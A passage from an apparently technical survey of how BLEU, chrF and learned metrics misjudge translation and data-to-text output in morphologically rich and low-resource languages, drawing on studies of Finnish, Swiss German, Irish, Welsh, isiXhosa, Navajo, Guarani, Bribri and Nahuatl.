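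They proposed a different measure, cross-mutual information (XMI), which compares two models. One is a language model that predicts the target sentence without seeing the source, and the other is the translation model, which does see it. Each model's uncertainty H is the average number of bits it needs to encode the target sentence, so a lower number means better prediction. XMI is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing the source:

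XMI(S → T) = H_LM(T) − H_MT(T | S)

Researchers trained 40 translation systems between English and 20 other European languages on the same 190,733 sentences from the European Parliament, so the content was identical in every language.

| Direction | BLEU | Bits without the source | Bits with the source | XMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish to English | 38.2 | 154.2 | 62.0 | 92.1 |
| English to Finnish | 30.5 | 158.6 | 60.6 | 98.0 |
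| Estonian to English | 39.3 | 154.2 | 61.4 | 92.8 |
| English to Estonian | 27.7 | 162.5 | 62.4 | 100.2 |
| Average into English | 43.5 | 154.2 | 57.3 | 96.9 |
| Average from English | 38.7 | 159.6 | 57.5 | 102.1 |

Given the source text, the model translating into Finnish predicted its target text slightly better than the model translating from Finnish, but its BLEU score was 7.7 points lower. BLEU and XMI agreed well among systems translating into English, whose BLEU scores can be compared with each other. The study also found no significant evidence that languages with many word forms are harder to translate into.

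XMI measures how much probability a model assigns to the reference, not the quality of the text the model writes, and the study included no human ratings. The study therefore doesn't establish that the Finnish translations were as good as the English ones, but it does show that a gap of eight or even twelve BLEU points between two target languages is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

A shared tokeniser doesn't solve this problem, because the same sentence still breaks into different numbers of pieces in different languages. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* reports that its baseline model averaged about 20 spBLEU into English and 16 from English, and concludes that translation from English was much worse, but part of that gap may come from the metric.

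For the same reason, there can be no general table of good BLEU scores. Haddow, Bawden and colleagues (2021) warn in *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* that metrics lack calibration for low-resource language pairs. They add that metrics may be less reliable when all the systems are poor, as is common for these languages.

### Compounds, word order and scripts

Changes at the beginnings of words also cause mismatches. In Welsh, *cath* is "cat" and *fy nghath* is "my cat", and changes like this contribute to low BLEU scores in both Welsh and Irish. German joins nouns into single words, so a reference may have *Krankenhausverwaltung* ("hospital administration") where an output has *Verwaltung des Krankenhauses*, which means the same but shares no complete word with it.

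Polysynthetic languages can express a whole clause in one verb. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2025 Shared Tasks on Machine Translation* (de Gibert, Pugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition covering 14 indigenous languages of the Americas, several of them polysynthetic. In one task, systems had to rewrite short sentences as grammar exercises. The Nahuatl sentences averaged 3.05 words, and the words averaged 7.7 letters, with the longest at 20. A sentence of three words or fewer adds nothing to BLEU's four-word precision, so that quarter of the formula depends only on the longer sentences.

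The sentences are short partly because they are exercises, which are short in any language. The Bribri sentences in the same task averaged only 3.75 words, even though those words averaged just 3.4 letters. The organisers chose chrF++ as the main metric for the translation task because BLEU often penalises a different form of the right word, but they also reported BLEU.

Free word order also lowers BLEU. The last output in the Turkish table has all three words right, in an order common in speech, but neither of its word pairs occurs in the reference. Its smoothed BLEU score of 39.7 is only five points above the score for the output with the wrong ending. chrF penalizes reordering less because most of the character sequences it compares lie inside words. In *METEOR-Hindi*, Gupta, Venkatapathy and Sangal give free word order and rich word forms as the two reasons why BLEU misjudges translations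 into Hindi. They added Hindi-specific features to METEOR, an older metric with more flexible word matching.

In Burmese or Khmer, a tokeniser that splits only at spaces counts a whole phrase as one word, so a single wrong character makes the phrase a mismatch. Splitting the text into characters avoids this but can change the ranking of systems. In the FLORES-101 tests, the rank correlation between BLEU on characters and BLEU on ordinary words was 0.75 for Chinese but only 0.31 for Tamil.

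What counts as one character depends on the script and on how the text is stored. Haddow and colleagues note that in the scripts of Gujarati, Tamil and Khmer, two Unicode code points (the numbers that computers store for characters) can represent one written symbol. chrF counts code points, so a missing vowel sign may count as a missing letter. Similarly, a computer can store "é" as one code point or as "e" followed by an accent. The two look identical on screen but do not match unless the software first converts them to the same form.

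Tone marks can distinguish words. In Yorùbá, *ọkọ* is "husband" and *ọkọ̀* is "vehicle". Many people leave the marks out when they type, and readers usually work out the meaning from context. BLEU counts a word with a missing mark as a wrong word. If an output matched the reference except that half of its words, chosen at random, were missing marks, its BLEU score would be about 18 by the formula above. chrF would fall less, because the unmarked letters around each gap still match. Like BLEU, though, chrF would penalize a harmless omission about as much as a wrong mark that changed the meaning.

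### Languages without a standard spelling

Some languages have no agreed spelling, so two native speakers may write the same sentence differently. According to de Gibert and colleagues, this is often true of the indigenous languages in their competition. The Nahuatl training data included texts from the colonial era, while the test sentences were in modern Huasteca Nahuatl. A system that learns older or regional spellings can lose points for words it has translated correctly.

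*A Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Translation Metrics on Dialects Without Standard Orthography* (Aepli, Amrhein and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of this problem. It covers the Bern and Zurich dialects of Swiss German, which people write as they speak them. Two native speakers, one for each dialect, translated 1,997 sentences of English news to serve as references. Ten systems then translated the same news into each dialect. Nine were neural, and one applied hand-written rules word by word to a Standard German translation. Native speakers of each dialect rated the outputs. They saw the English source but not the reference, so its spelling could not influence them.

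The researchers also built a challenge set to separate spelling from meaning. They took pairs of translations of the same sentence, A and B, that had both received a perfect rating, and changed the meaning of one by hand to make a third version, C. A metric passes if it scores C below both A and B by more than the difference between its scores for A and B.

In one of their triples, BLEU penalizes spelling differences more than a change in meaning. Version A is *Sechs Mitarbeiter si wäge Verletzige behandlet worde*, "Six members of staff have been treated for injuries". Version B has the same words but spells *Sechs*, *si* and *wäge* as *Sächs*, *sy* and *wäg*. Version C keeps A's spelling but replaces *behandlet*, "treated", with *beschtraft*, "punished". If A were the reference, B would score 36.6 and C would score 59.5.

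The second column of the table gives the share of system pairs that each metric put in the same order as the raters did, counting only pairs whose ratings differed significantly. The Kendall coefficients are for single sentences. The last two rows are for COMET models that the researchers trained themselves.

| Metric | System pairs in the right order | Kendall, Bern | Kendall, Zurich | Challenge set, Bern | Challenge set, Zurich |
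|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 74.0% | 0.142 | 0.163 | 13.5% | 19.4% |
| chrF | 75.3% | 0.076 | 0.079 | 12.1% | 14.5% |
| COMET-20 | 76.6% | 0.205 | 0.227 | 25.0% | 29.8% |
| COMET-22 | 76.6% | 0.184 | 0.212 | 24.3% | 30.6% |
| New COMET model | 74.0% | 0.180 | 0.194 | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| The same, with Swiss German text | 79.2% | 0.286 | 0.317 | 32.0% | 34.7% |

The existing metrics hardly differ at ranking whole systems. The percentages are consistent with a total of 77 pairs, which would mean COMET got just two more right than BLEU. All of the metrics are weak on single sentences, and chrF is the weakest. This is surprising because matching characters should help most where spelling varies. chrF's advantage over BLEU in other languages may therefore not carry over to single sentences in an unstandardised dialect.

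Every metric failed the challenge set more often than it passed. Aepli and colleagues compare the results with a chance rate of 50 percent, but under their definition random scores would pass only about 17 percent of the time. Version C has to score lowest of the three, which happens a third of the time by chance, and the gap below the middle score has to be larger than the gap above it, which happens in about half of those cases. BLEU and chrF are close to 17 percent, and the COMET models are above it, although their encoder, XLM-R, was not trained on Swiss German.

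The last row of the table shows the effect of training on plain text in the dialect. The researchers continued XLM-R's training on 500,000 Swiss German sentences from the web, then trained COMET on the usual WMT ratings, which include none for Swiss German. The sentence-level coefficients rose by more than half, but the model's system-level correlation for English into Chinese fell from 0.626 to 0.450.

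Another method, meant for languages with less text, adds random typing errors to 15 percent of the words in the rating data to help the model tolerate unfamiliar spellings. This method needs no text in the dialect, but the gain was smaller, raising the coefficients to 0.223 for Bern and 0.233 for Zurich.

A simpler response is to report several overlap metrics together. Her and Kruschwitz (2024), in *Investigating Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, did this for German and Bavarian, partly because Bavarian spelling varies. Their best system into Bavarian scored 63.4 BLEU, 76.3 chrF and 31.9 TER, and all three metrics ranked their three systems in the same order. But all three compare the output with a single reference in one writer's spelling, so their agreement does not independently confirm the ranking. The best system into German scored 73.4 BLEU, ten points higher,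 and the spelling of the Bavarian references may account for part of that gap.

### Attempts to repair the score

Splitting words into smaller pieces lets BLEU give credit for partly correct words. Suppose a tokeniser split the Turkish reference into *Çocuk-lar ev-ler-imiz-de oyn-uyor* and split the output containing *evimizde* in the same way. All seven pieces of the output would match, as would five of its six pairs, and BLEU would be 51.5 without any smoothing. spBLEU also splits words, but it chooses the pieces using letter statistics, so they may not match meaningful parts of words.

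Splitting words into smaller units raises the BLEU score whether or not the translation has improved. *Improving the Performance of Neural Machine Translation Involving Morphologically Rich Languages* (2016) splits Tamil words into morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning, and reports a large rise in BLEU. It attributes part of the rise to the larger number of units in each sentence.

*A Hybrid Morpheme-Word Representation for Machine Translation of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2019) shows how large the effect can be. It scored three systems translating from English into Finnish, first by words and then by morphemes:

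| System | BLEU on words | BLEU on morphemes |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 14.82 | 55.64 |
| Word-based | 14.58 | 53.05 |
| Morpheme-based | 14.08 | 55.26 |

Both versions of BLEU rank the hybrid first, but they disagree on the other two systems. BLEU on morphemes gives a higher score to the system built from morphemes, but people's pairwise judgements of the outputs agreed better with BLEU on words. For Turkish summaries, however, *Morphosyntactic Evaluation for Text Summarization in Morphologically Rich Languages* found that overlap metrics agreed better with human judgements when they split words by their grammatical structure. Splitting words can therefore improve a metric, but a researcher needs human ratings in the language to know whether it has.

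Other repairs add linguistic knowledge. *BLEU+* (Tantuǧ, Oflazer and El-Kahlout, 2008) adapts BLEU to Turkish by giving partial credit when two words have similar endings or related roots. It identifies related roots using WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. This addresses the actual problem, since *evimizde* would score higher than a word meaning "in our prisons". But it requires a program that can analyse word structure and a database of word meanings, and most low-resource languages have neither.

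AdaBLEU has a similar limitation. Chauhan and Daniel designed it for languages with many word forms, and it combines BLEU with labels for each word's part of speech and grammatical role in the sentence. They report that it did better than several other metrics on test sets in different languages. But someone must first build a tagger and a parser for the language, and mistakes in the labels these tools produce would affect the score. The labels also carry little information about meaning, since "house" and "prison" are both nouns and can fill the same place in a sentence.

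Ouzerrout's UTER avoids these requirements by comparing only letters. It builds on TER's count of edits, but first rearranges the output's words to match the order of the reference, pairing words whose spelling is similar enough. It then gives a smaller penalty for replacing a word with one that shares many of its letters, and divides the weighted total by the length of the longer sentence. A missing or added word carries a larger penalty than a moved one.

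The abstract claims that UTER outperforms chrF, but the correlations with human ratings across the eight languages show the opposite:

| Metric | Pearson | Kendall | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| chrF | 0.430 | 0.291 | 47.2 | 46.6 |
| UTER | 0.361 | 0.242 | 53.3 | 51.6 |
| TER | 0.299 | 0.228 | 20.5 | 21.4 |
| BLEU | 0.265 | 0.180 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

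UTER is closer than chrF to the human scores only in its mean and median, and Ouzerrout chose its weights partly to bring those close to the human figures. A similar average doesn't help anyone choose between translations. Adding six points to every chrF score would produce nearly the same average without changing which translations score higher. UTER improves on TER and BLEU, but these results give no reason to prefer it to chrF.

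Many researchers keep BLEU and add human ratings. *Machine Translation between English and Syriac (East Syriac Dialect)* (2026) acknowledges that BLEU scores match human judgments less closely in languages with many word forms. It still uses BLEU as the main automatic metric so that readers can compare its results with earlier work on related languages. Native speakers also rate the Syriac translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and for fluency.

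People notice errors that letter matching misses, such as a negation in a single suffix. In the Turkish table, where the reference means "The children are playing in our houses", chrF gives 85.4 to "The children are not playing in our houses" and 77.9 to "The children are playing in our house". The output with the opposite meaning scores higher because *oynamıyor* differs from *oynuyor* by fewer letter sequences than *evimizde* does from *evlerimizde*. UTER has the same weakness because it also gives a smaller penalty to a wrong word that shares letters with the right one. If a system's only mistake were this negation error in one sentence out of fifty, its chrF score for the whole test set would fall by only about 0.3 points.

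## Descriptions of data in Irish, Welsh, Maltese, Breton and African languages

Data-to-text generation leaves a system more choice of wording than translation does. The WebNLG competitions test data-to-text systems on facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Germany, leaderName, Angela Merkel). A system has to state every fact it receives and add no others.

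*The 2023 WebNLG Shared Task on Low Resource Languages* (Cripwell, Belz and colleagues, 2023) describes a round devoted mainly to Irish, Welsh, Maltese and Breton. Professional translators saw each set of facts with an English description and translated the description, which produced 1,778 test items per language. Irish, Welsh and Maltese have one reference per item, and Breton has 1.28 on average. The 13,211 training texts in each language were machine translations.

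### Good ratings and low scores

The winning system was not trained on WebNLG. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022, was given a few examples and generated an English text, which Google Translate then translated into the target language. In *High-quality Data-to-Text Generation for Severely Under-Resourced Languages*, Lorandi and Belz (2024), who developed the system, compared its scores with GPT-3.5's scores for English text.

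| Metric | English | Irish | Welsh | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 52.7 | 20.4 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| chrF++ | 69.1 | 51.0 | 54.8 | 52.5 |
| TER (lower is better) | 42 | 69 | 64 | 65 |
| COMET | 0.831 | 0.743 | 0.794 | 0.674 |

Professional translators rated the outputs for 100 of the test items in each of the three languages, along with the human-written references. They scored fluency from 1 to 5 and answered yes or no to three questions: whether the text expressed all the facts, kept to them, and avoided needless repetition. Lorandi and Belz helped organise the competition, so the organisers hid the systems' names from the raters, and an independent organiser checked that nobody had altered the outputs.

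The ratings showed no significant difference between the winning system and the references on any criterion. Average fluency was 3.83 for the system and 4.07 for the references in Irish, 3.25 and 3.28 in Welsh, and 4.06 and 4.27 in Maltese. The system's texts could still be worse. In Welsh, 77 percent of them expressed all the facts, compared with 84 percent of the references. With 100 texts each, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 percentage points, so the real gap could be 15 points.

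Members of Lorandi and Belz's research group and one collaborator rated the English texts, and they also found GPT-3.5 level with the references. Nobody rated the Breton texts. Google Translate was not available for Breton, so GPT-3.5 wrote the Breton directly. It scored 18.6 BLEU, against 10.1 for the only Breton entry in the competition. This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 improved on that entry, but not that its Breton is as good as a human's.

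Lorandi and Belz call the low BLEU scores a significant failure of the metric. They are right that a score of 20 did not mean poor text. But BLEU did put their system first in all three languages, and the raters also gave it the highest fluency of any system. The Irish results show how far that agreement goes:

| Text | BLEU | chrF++ | Fluency | Nothing added | Nothing omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
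| Human references | – | – | 4.07 | 81% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 and Google Translate | 20.4 | 51 | 3.83 | 83% | 85% |
| DCU/TCD-FORGe (hand-written rules) | 16.7 | 44 | 3.35 | 84% | 81% |
| CUNI-Wue (trained neural model) | 15.9 | 43 | 2.98 | 55% | 51% |
| IREL (trained English model, then translation) | 15.7 | 44 | 3.39 | 65% | 58% |

The three lower systems are within one BLEU point of each other, yet the rule-based one expressed all the facts in 81 percent of its texts and CUNI-Wue in 51 percent. Anyone choosing between them by BLEU or chrF++ would miss this large difference in accuracy. The rule-based system also scored 3.7 BLEU points below GPT-3.5, although the two were about equally accurate. The raters found GPT-3.5 more fluent, however, so ranking it higher is defensible.

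BLEU scores are even more misleading when compared across languages. IREL scored 21.0 BLEU in Welsh, slightly above the winning system's 20.4 in Irish, but raters found something missing from 53 percent of IREL's Welsh texts, compared with 15 percent of the winner's Irish texts.

### Why the scores fell so far

BLEU fell more than chrF++ partly because its formula multiplies precisions together. By the approximation used for the Turkish example, the English score corresponds to 77 percent of words matching and the Irish score to 53 percent, so a fall of about a third in matching words becomes a fall of three fifths in BLEU. chrF++, which does not multiply its precisions together, fell by about a quarter.

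Lorandi and Belz offer two explanations for the drop. One is that BLEU matches whole words, which is a disadvantage in languages whose words change form. They describe chrF++ and TER, by contrast, as character-based. But TER normally counts edits to whole words, and it also worsened sharply, from 42 edits per 100 reference words in English to 69 in Irish. The Russian results from the same competition are stronger evidence against this explanation. Russian words also take many forms, yet the best Russian system scored 54.7 BLEU and 69 chrF++, about the same as GPT-3.5 in English.

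Their other explanation is that GPT-3.5 had probably seen the English WebNLG texts in training but could not have seen the new references in the other languages. This is plausible, though they offer no direct evidence. More generally, a system that has learned the references' style scores higher for the same quality of writing. In English, a system that Amazon had trained on WebNLG data scored 54.0 BLEU, slightly above GPT-3.5's 52.7. But significantly more of GPT-3.5's texts expressed all the facts, 93 percent against 82 percent of Amazon's.

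The Russian scores follow the same pattern. The two best systems, both trained on WebNLG's Russian texts, scored above 54 BLEU, while IREL, which machine-translated English output, scored 36.0. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality, but the human ratings can't show whether it does, because three of the four Russian raters who completed the process failed the agreement test in their training.

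BLEU scores also depend on the number of references, because a phrase counts as a match if it appears in any of them. Russian items have 2.5 references on average. Many English items also have several references, but the translators for Irish, Welsh and Maltese worked only from the first. Lorandi and Belz compare their English scores directly with those from the 2020 competition, so they presumably used all the English references. Part of the fall from 52.7 would then come from having fewer references to match.

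Translation adds a second source of difference in wording. GPT-3.5's English differs from the English reference, and Google Translate's output then differs from what a human translator would write. If the two kinds of difference are independent, the shares of matching words multiply, and so, by the approximation above, do the BLEU scores. English text that scores 52.7, translated into Irish by a system that would score 39 on its own, would get 20.4. The equivalent translation scores are 48 for Welsh and 40 for Maltese. Those are respectable for machine translation, so the results in the table are roughly what a good system of this kind would get against a single translated reference, and they can be explained without assuming that BLEU has failed.

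### Missing and invented facts

BLEU has no way of telling which words carry the facts. One WebNLG example is about Trane, a company founded in La Crosse in 1913 with 29,000 employees. Suppose the reference is "Trane was founded in La Crosse in 1913 and has 29,000 employees." Ignoring punctuation and capital letters, three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | Fault | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
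| Trane was founded in La Crosse in 1913 and has 92,000 employees. | Wrong number | 82.7 |
| Trane was founded in La Crosse in 1913. | Fact missing | 60.7 |
| Founded in La Crosse in 1913, Trane employs 29,000 people. | None | 45.5 |

The only correct text gets the lowest score. More references would help if one of them used "employs", but BLEU would still count the wrong number in the first output as only one mismatched word.

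BLEU has some relation to accuracy, because weak systems tend to get both the wording and the facts wrong. Cripwell and colleagues correlated the metrics with ratings of individual texts. BLEU's Pearson correlation with the absence of omissions was 0.33 in Welsh, 0.23 in Maltese and 0.17 in Irish. Its correlation with fluency was 0.23 in Welsh, 0.24 in Maltese and 0.25 in Irish. chrF++ correlated more strongly than BLEU with the ratings for fluency, additions and omissions in all three languages, but only by 0.03 to 0.05. TER also correlated more strongly than BLEU in every case.

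Noisy ratings partly explain the weak correlations. Only one person rated each text, and raters agreed poorly on fluency even in the training exercise, with a kappa of about 0.25. They agreed much better on omissions, with a kappa of about 0.86, so the low coefficients for omissions are mostly due to the metrics.

Cripwell and colleagues suggest that similarity to a reference predicted quality better when developers trained their systems on texts from the same collection as the references, but the evidence is mixed. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) tested such systems in English and found that no metric reached even a moderate correlation with ratings of single texts. The weakness is therefore not limited to small languages or large language models. It has persisted partly because few researchers look for it. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) reports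 that most papers in the field either included no human evaluation or did not check whether it agreed with their metrics.

### Tables in Hausa, Igbo, Swahili and Yorùbá

WebNLG systems must state all the facts they receive, which limits how much two correct texts can differ. In *TaTa*, Gehrmann, Ruder and colleagues (2022) set a less restrictive task, in which a system writes one sentence about a table and can choose what to say. They collected charts from 71 reports by the Demographic and Health Surveys Program, which gathers data on health and population, and had people copy them into tables. Professional translators then put the tables into every language in the set: Arabic, English, French, Hausa, Igbo, Portuguese, Swahili and Yorùbá.

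One of their tables shows that 18% of women and 40% of men own a home, and that 15% of women and 34% of men own land. One reference gives the two figures for women, and another describes men as more than twice as likely to own a home. Both are correct, but they share few words. Each test table has at least three references, far fewer than the number of true sentences someone could write about it.

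Speakers of each language judged each output sentence with its table in front of them. They first decided whether the sentence was understandable, allowing for small grammatical mistakes. If it was, they decided whether the table supported everything in it, and a single wrong number or label made it fail. For each sentence that passed, they recorded whether writing it required comparing table cells and how many cells it drew on. Only one person judged each sentence, but on a sample the judgements agreed closely with the researchers' own.

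Forty-four percent of the sentences from the largest model, a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5, passed both tests. Only 53 percent of the references passed both. Many references failed because they came from reports, where the surrounding text supplied information that was not in the chart. An output could therefore lose points for omitting information that the model was not given.

Gehrmann and colleagues tested ROUGE, which counts shared words as BLEU does, but not BLEU itself. The table shows how closely each metric matched judgements of whether a sentence was both understandable and supported.

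| Metric | Compares the output with | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, word pairs | References | 0.11 to 0.13 |
| chrF | References | 0.16 |
| BLEURT-20 | References | 0.12 |
| Table F1 (words shared with the table) | Table | 0.05 |
| StATA | References | 0.53 |
| StATA | Table and references | 0.61 |
| StATA | Table | 0.66 |

BLEU would probably have done about as badly as ROUGE, since both depend on matching word sequences. BLEURT-20, a multilingual trained metric, did no better than the overlap metrics. Training on translation ratings did little to prepare it for checking whether a sentence follows from a table. Even for understandability, which is easier to judge, its correlation was only 0.22.

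Gehrmann and colleagues created a metric for this task, StATA, by training the 13-billion-parameter mT5 to predict 1 for a sentence that had passed both tests and 0 for any other. The training set had about 3,000 judgements, covering a reference and three outputs for each development table. The version given only the table and the output did best. It would score a good sentence higher than a bad one about 91 percent of the time. Adding the references made it slightly worse, perhaps because they often describe a different part of the table.

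A few thousand judgements were therefore enough to build a useful metric for languages that had no such ratings before. The starting model also had to be large, because a much smaller mT5 trained the same way reached only 0.21. StATA was trained on ratings of one-sentence descriptions of health statistics, and the study does not show that it would work on other texts.

The choice of metric changed the conclusions about the systems. Training the largest model on all the languages together instead of one at a time raised its average chrF from 39 to 40, but raised its average StATA score from 0.28 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also trained a model on each language separately and tested it on the others. Hausa and Yorùbá were the best training languages according to an average of the standard metrics, while Swahili was the best according to StATA. This second result is less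 certain because people had judged only the models trained on all languages together, so it is unknown how well StATA agrees with human judgments of the single-language models.

### Checking the facts in isiXhosa

Training a metric on human judgements is not the only way to check accuracy. Meyer and Buys (2024), in *Triples-to-isiXhosa (T2X)*, used the structure of the data instead. Their dataset contains single WebNLG facts with descriptions in isiXhosa, a South African language that builds long words from many small parts. First-language speakers translated the descriptions from English. Most test facts have two or three references, because even a short sentence can take several forms. Two references for the fact about Angela Merkel are:

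*Inkokeli yaseJamani ngu-Angela Merkel* ("The leader of Germany is Angela Merkel")

*U-Angela Merkel yinkokeli yaseJamani* ("Angela Merkel is the leader of Germany")

When split at spaces, these sentences share two of their four words and no word pairs. In a similar four-word sentence, one system wrote *UNorbu Lammert* where the reference had *UNorbert Lammert*, and got the rest right. That output matches three of the four words and two of the three word pairs. With only one reference, BLEU would give a higher score to the sentence about a person who does not exist than to a correct sentence in a different order.

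Meyer and Buys checked names and relations separately. Some names stay the same in isiXhosa, and others are translated, such as *Mzantsi Afrika* for South Africa. A system was supposed to copy the English name from the data if it also appeared in the reference, and translate it otherwise. Meyer and Buys scored these decisions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. To check relations, they trained a language model to identify the relation a text expressed, then ran it on the systems' outputs. The table shows five of the nine systems.

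| System | BLEU | Subject F1 | Object F1 | Relation correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, standard word pieces | 27.6 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 87.7% |
| Translation model that learns to split words | 24.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 83.8% |
| Copying model that learns to split words | 20.0 | 80.9 | 80.4 | 70.6% |
| mT5-large | 19.9 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 69.4% |
| Copying model, standard word pieces | 18.9 | 67.1 | 75.9 | 75.4% |

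The model with the highest BLEU score was best at expressing relations but not at handling names. The last model in the table, which produced *UNorbu*, was by far the worst of the five at handling subjects, yet it expressed relations better than mT5-large and scored only one BLEU point less.

Overall agreement is closer than in these cases. Across all nine systems, BLEU has a rank correlation of 0.95 with relation accuracy, 0.88 with the object scores and 0.62 with the subject scores. chrF++ ranks the systems in exactly the same order as BLEU. A developer who used BLEU to choose a system would have made a reasonable choice, but would not have known that some systems were garbling names.

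The checks also make errors. The model that identifies relations was right for only 85 percent of human-written texts, so a difference of a few points between systems may mean little. The test for names covers only whether a system copies or translates a name, so a system that replaced an English name with the wrong isiXhosa one would seem to pass. Meyer and Buys report no human ratings that could show how much these errors matter. Still, the method shows developers what kind of mistake to fix. It needs only the data and references that a team already has, plus an encoder that covers the language.

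### When the output is gibberish

For languages with even less text, evaluators first need to know whether the output makes any sense. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, Markle, Iranmanesh and Wein (2025) trained models to turn graphs of a sentence's meaning back into the sentence. The graphs covered English, Chinese and four indigenous languages of the Americas: Arápaho, Navajo, Sanapaná and Kukama. The training set had 256 sentences in Arápaho and 371 in Navajo.

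One model's early BERTScores were 0.780 for Arápaho and 0.799 for Navajo, not far below the 0.825 that the best models later reached for English. But Markle and colleagues doubted that BERTScore, METEOR or BLEU could evaluate these languages, so they showed the output to speakers of Arápaho and Navajo. The speakers said that it imitated the look of the languages but was nonsensical and ungrammatical. The researchers dropped the four languages from the rest of their evaluation.

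This was a consultation rather than a formal rating study, but the result was clear enough to decide the question. The high scores have two likely causes. Multilingual BERT, the encoder that BERTScore normally uses for languages other than English, was not trained on any of the four languages. BERTScore also gives fairly high scores to very bad text in languages the encoder does know. In the same study, an untrained English baseline mixed labels from the graph into its sentences and still got a BERTScore of 0.702. Readers gave it 1.44 out of 4 for fluency, and its BLEU score was 3.8. A BLEU score near zero would at least have been a warning, although the Turkish examples showed that good text can also score near zero when its words are long.

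One simple test for this kind of failure uses a dictionary. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) measures the share of words in a generated text that do not appear in a dictionary of the target language. Two people also rate each text's fluency from 1 to 5. The dictionary test needs no references and can catch text in the wrong language or made of invented words, but not real words in a meaningless order. It would also wrongly flag valid verb forms in Navajo or Arapaho, where a verb has far more forms than a dictionary is likely to list.

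Learned metrics can be much better than BLEU at scoring text generated from data when their encoder covers the language. *Pre-Trained Language-Meaning Models for Multilingual Parsing and Generation* (2023) compared metrics with experts' judgements of whether text generated from a meaning representation had kept the meaning. COMET, a learned metric, agreed well with the experts, while BLEU agreed poorly and had a negative correlation in English. English has few word forms and plenty of training data, so complex morphology and scarce data can't explain that negative correlation.

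Belarusian is between these extremes, since multilingual encoders cover it but few people have tested metrics on it. In *Adapting Definition Modeling for New Languages*, Kazakouskaya, Mickus and Siewert (2025) trained models to write dictionary definitions for Belarusian words in context. A native speaker rated definitions of 77 words for fluency and for how well they conveyed the meaning. Spearman's correlation with the meaning ratings was 0.13 for BLEU, 0.26 for BERTScore, 0.34 to 0.40 for four versions of BLEURT, and 0.40 for chrF++. So chrF++, which is based on matching characters and needs no training, did as well as the best trained metric. No metric's correlation with the fluency ratings exceeded 0.14.

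BLEU did much better at showing whether the system as a whole was improving. When Kazakouskaya and colleagues increased the training data from 1 percent of their collection to all of it, BLEU rose from about 8 to 14, and the average meaning rating rose from 0.32 to 0.60 out of 1. All the other metrics also rose. These versions differed only in their starting model and amount of training data, and Reiter's review found BLEU suited to this kind of comparison.

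A large language model can judge a text without any reference, and it sometimes does better than every metric that needs one. *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text* (2025) found that, for sentences that mix two languages, no reference-based metric had a correlation above 0.09 with people's preferences, while a GPT model's scores agreed more closely with those preferences. The advantage is less certain in low-resource languages, where *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (2025) found that LLM judges agreed notably less with people than they did in English, French or German. Its judges included GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5, which are several generations old, so the gap may have narrowed. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* cites earlier benchmarks with the same pattern, including for languages not written in the Latin alphabet.

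## Translation into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl

In 2025, AmericasNLP, a workshop on language technology for the indigenous languages of the Americas, held a competition for metrics that score translations from Spanish into Guarani, Bribri and Nahuatl. The winner would be the metric whose scores best matched human ratings. The organisers, de Gibert and colleagues, received 11 metrics from three teams and compared them with BLEU and chrF++.

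The translations came from systems in the previous year's translation competition, which Ebrahimi, de Gibert and colleagues (2024) describe in *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2024 Shared Task on Machine Translation*. Bilingual speakers read each Spanish sentence with its translation and rated the translation from 1 to 5 for meaning and from 1 to 5 for fluency. The two ratings counted equally. For each language, teams received 100 rated sentences to develop their metrics, and the organisers kept another 200 for the test. All the coefficients are therefore sentence-level.

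### Long words and short words

Guarani has about 6.5 million speakers, mainly in Paraguay, where it is an official language. Nahuatl is a group of more than 30 varieties with about 1.6 million speakers. Both build long words from parts whose spelling mostly stays the same. In one variety of Nahuatl, *nechinnextiliah* means "they show them to me" and *tetlanextiliah* means "they show things to people". The two words share their last nine letters, and chrF++ counts this overlap but BLEU does not.

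Bribri has about 7,000 speakers in southern Costa Rica. Its words are short, and its spelling marks tone with accents and other signs. De Gibert and colleagues describe it as fusional, which means a single ending or sound change can express several things at once.

The table gives the average length of the test references and the Spearman correlations with the human ratings. The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals.

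| Language | Words per sentence | Letters per word | BLEU | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarani | 6.4 | 7.4 | 0.47 (0.35–0.57) | 0.67 (0.59–0.74) |
| Bribri | 11.2 | 4.7 | 0.45 (0.33–0.56) | 0.45 (0.33–0.56) |
| Nahuatl | 6.8 | 7.8 | 0.35 (0.23–0.47) | 0.68 (0.60–0.75) |

The average is 0.42 for BLEU and 0.60 for chrF++. The Pearson averages are 0.39 and 0.52.

In the 2025 translation competition, the best entries scored 2.0 BLEU into Nahuatl, 4.6 into Bribri and 5.5 into Guarani. By the approximation used for the Turkish example, a typical sentence has one or two matching words in Nahuatl, three in Bribri and two in Guarani. With so few matches, BLEU can distinguish only a few levels of quality. The references translate the same Spanish sentences, so chrF++ has a similar amount of text to compare in all three languages, about 50 letters per sentence.

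De Gibert and colleagues suggest that word structure partly explains why chrF++ does well in Nahuatl and badly in Bribri. This is plausible because when the pieces of a word keep their spelling, two words that share letters usually share some meaning, which is less reliable in a fusional language. But Bribri is the only fusional language in the comparison, and it also differs from the other two in its short words, its tone marks and the people who rated it, any of which could be responsible. Noisy ratings are a less likely cause, since the best entry reached a Pearson correlation of 0.65 in Bribri, about the same as in Nahuatl.

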